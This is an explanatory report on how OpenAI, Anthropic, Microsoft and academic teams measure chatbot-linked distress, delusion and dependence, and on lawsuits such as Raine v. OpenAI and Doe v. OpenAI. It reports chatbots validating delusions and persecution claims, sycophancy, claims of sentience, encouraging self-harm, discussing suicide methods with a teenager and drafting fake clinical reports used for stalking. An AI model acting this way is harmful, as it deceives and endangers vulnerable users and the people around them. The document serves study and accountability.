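OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, which would be impossible if its staff reviewed everyone a counting classifier might flag. The classifier in the example above flags about 1.76 million people a week, or 10,500 an hour. At ten minutes a case, OpenAI would need about 1,750 reviewers on duty at all times. A small team can manage only if few people enrol or if the software passes on only the most alarming conversations. Even then, the workload may be too heavy. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. OpenAI staff have probably never reviewed the cases of most of the 1.2 million people in the suicide estimate.

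The second measure, which the company calls safety summaries, deals with danger that becomes clear only across several conversations. Someone might write about despair on Monday and ask an innocent-sounding question about medicines on Thursday. A specially trained model now writes short factual notes about the first conversation, and ChatGPT can consider them in the second. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says the company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

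In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe answers improved by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others. Separate training on long single conversations brought gains of 50 and 16 percent respectively. OpenAI again left out the starting levels, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 percent to 60 percent, or from 60 percent to 90 percent. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a little worrying because the notes record whether somebody is suicidal.

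Safety summaries also change what OpenAI has on file because a summary, unlike a prevalence estimate, is useful only if it is attached to a particular user's account. If that user later dies, OpenAI may have had a written warning that no employee ever read, and a court would have to decide whether the company knew of the danger.

Both measures focus on self-harm, and the summaries also cover harm to others. Neither is meant for delusions like Brooks's. Users who are emotionally dependent on ChatGPT but in no immediate danger would not trigger them either, although OpenAI's estimate suggests that there are as many of them as there are users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning.

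### The figures on teenagers

OpenAI's two announcements in May contained no new prevalence estimates. In October 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections that it had launched on August 18. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

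The new figures mainly covered time spent on ChatGPT. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The low average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the MIT trial and the Brooks case both suggest looking at the heaviest users. By then ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. If only 50 million of them were teenagers, 2 percent would be a million teenagers.

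OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes, and presented this as a sign that its measures were working. But many people who have been chatting for a long time would have stopped in that time anyway, so only a randomised test could show the reminder's effect.

On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published its own tests of the teenage version of ChatGPT, using more than a dozen test accounts. It found that parents often got late alerts, or none, when the accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and that ChatGPT did not consistently recommend a crisis line or professional help. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its protections work. The company said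 most of the tests had probably finished before alerts became active, which can take several hours after a parent links an account.

Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had triggered an alert promptly. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects had triggered any alert. About a dozen accounts are too few to estimate how often the system fails among real families. When OpenAI launched the version for teenagers, Common Sense Media had already asked how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. OpenAI could measure the delay from its own records, but missed alerts would be harder to count.

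## What Anthropic, Microsoft and outside researchers measure

In its published figures, OpenAI counts distressed users and messages. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, counts conversations and looks mainly at what Claude and the user are doing together. Microsoft's researchers propose measuring only the chatbot's side of the conversation. Two academic teams have instead started with people who say a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them.

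### Anthropic's way of reading chats

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool of the same name that Anthropic uses in its studies. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out identifying details. Clio groups similar answers, discards any group that comes from too few accounts, and writes a summary of each remaining group. A final check removes summaries that still contain private information, so staff see only general descriptions and totals. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented chats, Clio sorted the chats by topic with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

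Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. A company that could have looked for a harm at that price can hardly say that looking was too expensive. Privacy is also a weaker reason for not looking if no employee has to read the chats.

But this way of protecting privacy can hide rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would discard. If twelve users developed the same strange new delusion, Clio might discard their group before anyone saw it, although twelve similar reports about a medicine would probably interest a drug regulator.

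### Emotional conversations in April 2025

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations. It counts a conversation as affective if the user has an emotional or psychological reason for seeking relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. Affective conversations made up 2.9 percent of the total, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent. Claude resisted what the user said or wanted in fewer than 10 percent of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons.

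Users' language became slightly more positive as conversations went on, and Anthropic found the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. The measure is too crude to justify much reassurance. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a classifier that compared the tone of a user's first three and last three messages and ignored their subject. The classifier's instructions give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. It would therefore count a user as improving if they grew calm about dying or elated about a mission to save the world.

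Anthropic said it had not examined delusions or extreme use. It also couldn't say much about emotional dependence, because it had not followed users from one conversation to the next. The conversations date from April 2025, a month after people began emailing OpenAI's chief executive about their revelations. The study would probably have missed similar cases among Claude's users.

### Beliefs, values and actions

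*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies delusions and dependence by analysing 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, for what it calls situational disempowerment. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

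A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, shown in the last four rows of the table. The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the paper.

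| What the model rated | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or may soon be unsafe | 1 in 300 |
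| Attachment | The user's identity has become bound up with Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | The user cannot function without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority | The user submits to Claude as a ruler or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

In some of the severe cases, Claude answered users' claims that they were being persecuted or were prophets with "CONFIRMED". The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent (about 270). Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say things like "you made me do stupid things". The researchers could not follow up such complaints, as a drug company would, because they saw only summaries.

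More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating that close could still confuse moderate with severe. Moderately distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated a tenth as many conversations severe, those errors would make up about half of the conversations it rated severe.

The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of use. If millions more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall, even with no improvement for the people who confide in it.

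### The trend and the thumbs-up

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not use them to see whether the problem was growing. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

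The new models may have contributed, but the increase happened over several months, and the people giving ratings may have changed. As Claude makes fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining complaints. Anthropic could track the trend more reliably by keeping the labels after it deletes the chats, as OpenAI's researchers did in their study with MIT.

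Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to regret what they had done. But people who had adopted false beliefs, and appeared to act on them, still rated their conversations above average. A company that trains its model on these ratings may reward it for confirming false beliefs. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

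Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program used in training to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Selecting the answers it scored highest on 360 invented prompts did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Anthropic's usual training would probably not remove the problem unless that were an explicit aim.

The company has since done this for sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations and found sycophancy in 9 percent of them. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. Anthropic used these patterns to create artificial conversations about relationships, then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on them. In tests on relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic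 half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had also changed, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement.

Anthropic focused on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations. That is a reasonable way to help the most people, but spirituality may have been more urgent, since some of the severe delusions in the earlier study were about being a prophet or a god.

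### Measuring the chatbot instead of the user

It is hard to tell from a log whether a user is ill, but the log does record exactly what the chatbot wrote. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, therefore propose detecting risky behaviour in the chatbot's answers. The researchers, all at Microsoft, chose eight behaviours. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life history. In the others, it:

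- asks the user to stay because it needs them;
- presents itself as better than human company or a substitute for it;
- promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence;
- helps the user spy on somebody or expose their private information.

To build and test detectors, the researchers collected 47,062 responses from several language models, using prompts designed to bring out these behaviours. Another model labelled each response for all eight behaviours, and only 2.7 percent of the labels were positive. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4 percent of them. The team then compared four detectors on responses this person had labelled, averaging the results over the eight behaviours.

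| Detector | Precision | Recall | Language-model checks saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical classifier | 76% | 74% | All |
| Small neural network | 80% | 71% | All |
| Language model | 80% | 78% | None |
| Simple classifier, with a language model checking its flags | 86% | 76% | 73% |

The combined detector did best overall, but its precision on real conversations varied: it was 97 percent on a small set of answers to users with delusions and about 76 percent on excerpts from the companion app Replika. Replika often writes stage directions, such as a hug between asterisks, and it is debatable whether these count as claims to have a body.

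On ordinary chats, the combined detector flagged 1.5 percent of responses, while the language model alone flagged 0.4 percent. This is puzzling because the combined detector flags only what a language model confirms, so it should not flag more than the language model does. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the combined detector's flag rates for everyday use are best treated as provisional.

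A company can run Microsoft's detectors before release, compare versions, and act on the results without deciding whether anyone is mentally ill. The detectors may also help show when a conversation is going wrong. In logs from people with delusions, after a behaviour appeared, it was about 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next answer.

The approach doesn't take the user into account. An affectionate sentence may be harmless to one person and bad for another, and Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown which patterns predict harm. The list also omits telling people that their false beliefs are true, so ChatGPT could have praised Allan Brooks's bad mathematics for weeks without triggering any of the eight detectors. The researchers chose behaviours that are recognisable from a single answer, which isn't enough to recognise bad mathematics. The detectors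 would also miss a cold or useless reply to somebody who is suicidal. The researchers tested them on synthetic conversations and collections from earlier research, not on chats with Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people's chats. Some participants answered a survey seeking people harmed by chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

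The researchers defined 28 features of messages, such as a claim by the chatbot to be sentient, and used a language model to find them. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2 percent of its own. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This may mean that romance keeps people talking, or that people who are already attached both talk longer and express romantic interest.

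The team found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. One participant died by suicide. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases. The paper gives two different figures, 17 and 33.3 percent, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence.

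The researchers read every message that the language model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicide, but only 82 of the 133 flags for violence. Nearly four in ten flags for violence were wrong, even among people in serious trouble. The share would probably be higher among ordinary users.

### One hundred and eighty-five reports

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines reports that people submitted through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and reports with too little detail left 185, of which 95 came from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the 185 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. Over half of all 185 reports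 mentioned social isolation, a third the breakdown of a relationship, and four described a death by suicide.

People reporting on someone else were about 38 percentage points more likely than users to mention loss of insight, meaning that the affected person no longer recognised that something was wrong. This is a serious problem for any company that relies on users to report harm, because someone who still believes that a chatbot has chosen them as a prophet is unlikely to complain. Their family therefore needs a way to report the harm.

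Neither study can show how common these harms are, because both include only people who came forward, out of an unknown number of users. ChatGPT accounted for 68 percent of the reports, but it is also the most popular chatbot. Morrin and colleagues fairly describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection".

### Early warning, cause and access

A detector like Microsoft's can give a company the earliest warning of a behaviour it already knows to look for, because the detector can run before release. A complaint from a user or relative is more likely to reveal a harm the company didn't foresee. Most of the dated harms in the 185 reports began between April and September 2025, but the study appeared a year later. A company that received the same reports directly and had a clinician read them could have noticed the pattern much sooner. Anthropic has a procedure for assessing the risk when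 a user or outsider raises a safety concern.

None of these kinds of evidence can show on its own that a chatbot caused harm. An A/B test would come closest if it measured both the chatbot's risky behaviour and the users' distress, and if the company then asked some of those users how they were doing.

Only the company can run such a test on its live product, and only it has the complete logs and the number of people who used each version. Users can give researchers their own logs, but Moore and colleagues couldn't identify the model that nine of their 19 participants had used. Families and doctors know things that a company can't see in its logs, such as whether somebody lost a job or went into hospital.

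In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study their own questions with its data. The groups saw only categories and percentages, but were free to publish results that Anthropic disliked. One group, at Oxford, is studying how people feel while using Claude. None of the three projects was designed to measure psychological harm.

### Companion apps

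Anthropic warned in 2025 that services built for companionship or roleplay might see very different patterns, so Claude's low rates are a poor guide to Character.AI or Replika. When Moore and colleagues reviewed companies' statistics on emotional use, they cited OpenAI's estimates of distress and Anthropic's figure for affective conversations. For Replika they cited only the number of users, more than 40 million in 2025. They also noted a product change at Character.AI, which had announced an end to open-ended roleplay for under-18s.

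Outsiders have had to rely on what users choose to share. The Replika conversations in Microsoft's test were excerpts that 1,038 people had posted on Reddit, and people tend to post the chats that amuse or upset them. Of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project, 15 involved Character.AI and one involved Replika. Most Replika users have probably never heard of the project, so the single report is not evidence that Replika is safe.

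## Flagged messages and user complaints in the lawsuits against OpenAI

Most of the people suing OpenAI over ChatGPT are individuals and families, and their cases depend heavily on what the company knew about one account. That knowledge differed in two cases filed in San Francisco. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a teenager's parents allege that software flagged hundreds of his messages, and apparently nobody at the company read them. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman wrote to the company about a user who was stalking her, and someone at the company replied.

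### Adam Raine's 377 flags

Adam Raine died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. He had started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. His parents' original *Complaint* (2025), filed on August 26, included claims for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and offered to help him write a farewell note.

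In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image in Adam's chats and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age, and that by March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day.

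A confidence score is the program's estimate of how likely a message is to concern self-harm, not how likely the writer is to die, so a student's essay on *Hamlet* might score highly. More than half of Adam's flagged messages scored 50 percent or less. Any one of them would have been weak evidence, but hundreds of flags on one account, arriving faster each month, are much stronger evidence.

The Raines also say that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. That figure is weak evidence of how well the software detects such content, because very few messages contain it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so on ordinary traffic a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.95 percent of the time.

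The last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his mother found him, showed what he had prepared. OpenAI's software scored it 0 percent for self-harm. OpenAI could argue that the software therefore had no warning at the decisive moment. The Raines argue that a system with months of context should not have assessed the picture in isolation. Their argument seems stronger, because any sensible person who had read the earlier chats would have understood the picture.

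The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems produced these scores while Adam was alive, but this is not certain. The same figures were in the original complaint, as Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* shows, before OpenAI had to hand over any records. The family had Adam's chats from his devices, and outside developers can use the scoring tool they name, OpenAI's Moderation API, so their lawyers may have run the chats through it after his death. If they did, the figures show what OpenAI could have seen, but finding out what it recorded at the time would require its own logs.

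### What a flag set off

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described two different responses to danger. If the company detected a user planning to harm others, it sent the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers who could ban the account. If a user expressed suicidal intent, the model was trained to recommend professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States.

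That kind of advice does not depend on a classifier, and OpenAI described no human review for suicidal users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise reported that OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching chats for self-harm that spring. So a self-harm flag on Adam's account probably went to no one. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of his conversations.

The plaintiffs contrast OpenAI's handling of Adam's conversations with its handling of copyright. ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a whole book or a song's lyrics, and it refused when Adam asked for a picture of a famous public figure, so OpenAI plainly had the means to make it refuse a request. But refusing to provide song lyrics does the user little harm, while ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager at four in the morning might leave him with no one. The comparison is a stronger argument against specific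 answers ChatGPT gave, because OpenAI could have had it refuse to discuss suicide methods and still keep talking to him.

The Raines also rely on changes in OpenAI's published rules for its models. According to their complaint, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told models to refuse outright on self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI instead told them to give users a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

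The timing doesn't show that the February change caused the increase, because Adam's crisis was deepening in the same months. But the rules are useful evidence of what OpenAI knew. Someone there had to think about suicidal users to rewrite the instructions for them, and OpenAI rewrote those instructions twice before Adam died.

### Whether an unread flag is knowledge

If no employee saw the flags on Adam's messages, OpenAI probably had no actual knowledge that he was in danger, because storing a score in a database doesn't make anyone aware of the danger. The Raines write that OpenAI's systems "tracked" his crisis, which describes the software fairly but blurs the difference between software recording signs of danger and a person knowing about them.

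If the software was running as the Raines allege, OpenAI's staff knew that it produced self-harm flags, and they must have known whether anyone was reading them. If nobody was, the people who designed the company's procedures had actual knowledge of a gap in them. That may be enough for an ordinary negligence claim, because the jury would ask what a reasonable company would have done with the flags. For punitive damages in California, the Raines would need to show that a senior person consciously disregarded the danger. A memo in which a manager decided to leave self-harm flags unread would be much stronger evidence of that than the 377 flags.

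OpenAI could object that treating every unread flag as knowledge would punish it for running a classifier, since a company without one would have no flags to explain. Constructive knowledge weakens this objection, because it covers what a reasonable company would have found out, and the chats would be on the company's servers even without a classifier. The objection is stronger when it is about volume, because nobody can read every message that mentions suicide, and many users would be horrified if somebody tried.

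OpenAI could have ranked accounts by their flags instead of reading messages one by one. If one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning had as many flags as Adam had, OpenAI would have 1,200 accounts to review each week. At half an hour each, that would take 600 hours, or about 17 people working 35 hours a week. If the share were one in a hundred, OpenAI would need about 170 people. Both shares are invented, but OpenAI could calculate the real one from its logs, and a court would need it to decide whether leaving the flags unread was reasonable.

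### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows that it "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said that Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

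OpenAI also objected, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the family's original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that need more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December it reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

Nobody seems to dispute that Adam was suicidal before he used ChatGPT. The Raines' own complaint quotes him telling it that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history matters for causation, but it doesn't settle the case, because a product can be a substantial factor in a death without being the only one. It may even make OpenAI's failure to act look worse, since he told ChatGPT about it himself.

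The 100 referrals are similarly awkward for OpenAI. They are good evidence that ChatGPT did not simply encourage Adam, but they also mean that it gave a response meant for people in danger more than 100 times on one account, and the company had no procedure for noticing. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability, and pointed out that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to.

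### A complaint from a victim

The *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 9 by a woman identified as Jane Doe, concerns her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Over months of heavy use of GPT-4o, he became convinced that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. Doe knew he was dangerous without a classifier to tell her. When she urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

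He also had ChatGPT write what looked like clinical reports on her. One scored his integrity at 96 percent and hers at 26 percent. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues. Doe alleges that OpenAI received several warnings about him.

| Date in 2025 | What reached OpenAI | What OpenAI did, according to Doe |
|---|---|---|
| August 28 | An automated flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" | Closed his account and rejected his appeal the same day |
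| August 29 | A second look at the account, by a member of the safety team | Restored the account and apologised |
| Around August 31 | His emails, with a link to a report naming Doe, and then a plea for help in "a matter of life or death" | Treated the problem as one of access to his paid subscription, which it later restored |
| November 13 | Doe's own report, sent to the safety team and the support desk | Replied the next day, then did nothing more |

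In her report, Doe gave the man's name and email address, called him her stalker, and said that ChatGPT was worsening his delusions and making his harassment easier. She asked OpenAI to ban him and offered to supply documents. OpenAI replied from its support address, in a message signed with only a first name. It called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said it was carefully reviewing it. She says she heard nothing further. Within weeks he was leaving her threatening voicemails, and in January 2026 police arrested him. Prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and a court found him unfit to stand trial.

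If Doe's account of the emails is right, OpenAI had actual knowledge of her complaint, because a person read it, or at least answered it, and recognised that it was serious. Her evidence is a dated reply, while the Raines have to argue over whether unread flags count as knowledge. Allan Brooks had received only generic advice when he wrote to OpenAI about his delusions. Doe's answer was much better, but the company apparently took no more action.

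Her evidence about the August review is weaker. In the introduction to her complaint, Doe alleges that when the safety employee restored the account, it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But she knows those titles from a screenshot the man sent her around September 25, four weeks after the account was restored, and elsewhere in the complaint she uses them to show that he got worse after he regained access. The titles don't show what the employee saw. Doe had no access to his chat logs when she sued, and relied on his emails and the reports he sent her.

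The employee may have been right about the original flag. A man writing feverishly about suffocation could trigger a weapons classifier without planning to build a weapon. The mistake, if there was one, was to check only whether the flag was correct. A reviewer checking the account for weapons could have found a man losing touch with reality and fixated on a named woman, and would have needed instructions on what to do next.

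Doe's main claim is negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person one knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The claim fits her case because OpenAI took the man's account away and then gave it back. Her claims for failure to warn seem less promising because she already knew that he was stalking her, and a warning might have told her little that she hadn't already told OpenAI. She wanted OpenAI to ban him. But Adam Raine's parents did not know what their son was telling ChatGPT, and an alert of the kind OpenAI has since built might have changed what they did.

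### When OpenAI says it found out

OpenAI said that it suspended the man's account on April 8, 2026, "when it was first informed of the situation", in the words of Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That was the day before Doe sued, and the same day a criminal court ordered the man's release because the state had failed to move him to a mental health facility in time.

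This is hard to reconcile with the November 2025 email. Perhaps "the situation" meant his imminent release, which OpenAI could not have known about in November. Or perhaps the support desk never passed Doe's report to anyone who could act on it, and the people who made the statement first heard of her in April. The second explanation would be a poor defence. By the standard of the federal consumer-product rules, OpenAI knew once an employee understood the report, and it's difficult to call a report extremely serious without understanding it. Doe's complaint is also out of date on one point, since it alleges that OpenAI had still not suspended the account.

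Jane Doe asked the court for an emergency order and early access to evidence (*Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application*, 2026). On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17. The logs should show what was in the account when the employee restored it, but Doe would need internal messages and review notes to learn why the employee did so.

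The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, questioned the order because the man was not a party to the case and could not defend his own right to free speech, and because the same reasoning could let a court cut someone off from Gmail. This is a serious objection to a judge's order, but it has much less bearing on whether OpenAI should have closed the account itself, because a private company can enforce its own rules, and OpenAI's rules already banned harassment.

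OpenAI's reporting form may not have worked much better than its email addresses. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit. In September 2025 its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and talked with ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. They reported the 20 most harmful answers individually and got no response to 19 of the reports. This was only one test, and OpenAI may have read reports it didn't answer. But a user who gets no reply can't tell whether anyone read the report, and may not write again.

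### Who reads the chats

The Pulitzer Center reports that OpenAI's team for reading disturbing conversations is tiny and can't keep up. If the team was already overwhelmed, sending it every self-harm flag would have made the queue longer. OpenAI would also have needed more staff or a better way of choosing which accounts to read first.

OpenAI employs many more people to read chats to help improve its models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked internal documents, that these people read users' real prompts, which can include sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts their number in the hundreds.

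People can judge whether an answer is well written without being trained to decide whether its reader is about to die. But a company that has hundreds of contractors reading conversations to improve its product can't easily argue that reading them for safety would be too expensive, or that privacy prevents it.

Having contractors rate the prose in users' chats gives OpenAI another way to learn about harm, because someone working for the company may read a suicidal teenager's message. Whether OpenAI would then count as knowing might depend on whether the contractor could see whose chat it was and had a way to report it.

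### The coordinated cases in California

California courts can assign similar lawsuits from different counties to one judge, who manages them together before trial. In November 2025, lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs, including Brooks, asked for this in the ChatGPT cases. They argued that the cases involved the same defendants and the same version of the product, and would require searching terabytes of company data.

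On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate the cases in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The proceeding, JCCP 5431, began with twelve cases from four counties and is based in San Francisco. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case. The Raines had sued first and had the most to lose from waiting for the other plaintiffs.

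The order paused all twelve cases until the state appointed a judge to coordinate them. Until then, no party could file new challenges to the complaints or ask a court to compel the other side to hand over evidence. The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over discovery requests already under way, but negotiation is a weak way to obtain a company's internal research. The order also made OpenAI's own pending motion to halt proceedings unnecessary.

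The cases appear to be at an early stage. The coordinating court has issued no public ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether OpenAI had to warn its users, or whether it must hand over its research on distress. The order for the man's chat logs in *Doe* concerned one user's records, so it is a weak precedent for obtaining studies of all users. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on October 14, 2026, and expect them to join the coordinated proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

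The most relevant ruling so far comes from the federal case against Character.AI, in which the judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* noted that she also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. OpenAI can make the same argument in California, where the court does not have to follow her ruling.

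Coordinating the lawsuits should help most with evidence that the plaintiffs have in common. For example, every family could use the same documents to show how OpenAI handled self-harm flags in early 2025. Coordination will help less with causation, because each family still has to prove how ChatGPT affected one person.

### From a subpoena to nine state lawsuits

State governments have pursued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, which spares them much of that difficulty. Florida was the first. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a subpoena over the shooting at Florida State University. On June 1 he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so", and its footnote cites OpenAI's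 web page for parents about its parental controls.

The suit followed two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals, and that the company had cooperated with the police in both cases.

Later that month, several states jointly subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of its users. A subpoena can force a company to produce documents before anyone has sued it, so the states may first obtain internal research this way. Little is public about what they asked for. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported that a dozen attorneys general had not responded to questions about the subpoena. OpenAI said that it would respond "constructively", took the states' concerns seriously,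 and already had measures to protect its customers.

The subpoena came a few days after OpenAI filed papers for its initial public offering. Its internal figures now matter to investors too, because the Zicam ruling makes it risky to assure them that ChatGPT is safe while leaving out serious reports of harm.

The eight states that sued on October 14 used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. Including Florida's case, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. They could reach different results because consumer-protection laws vary by state, and OpenAI has to win all nine cases to avoid paying anyone.

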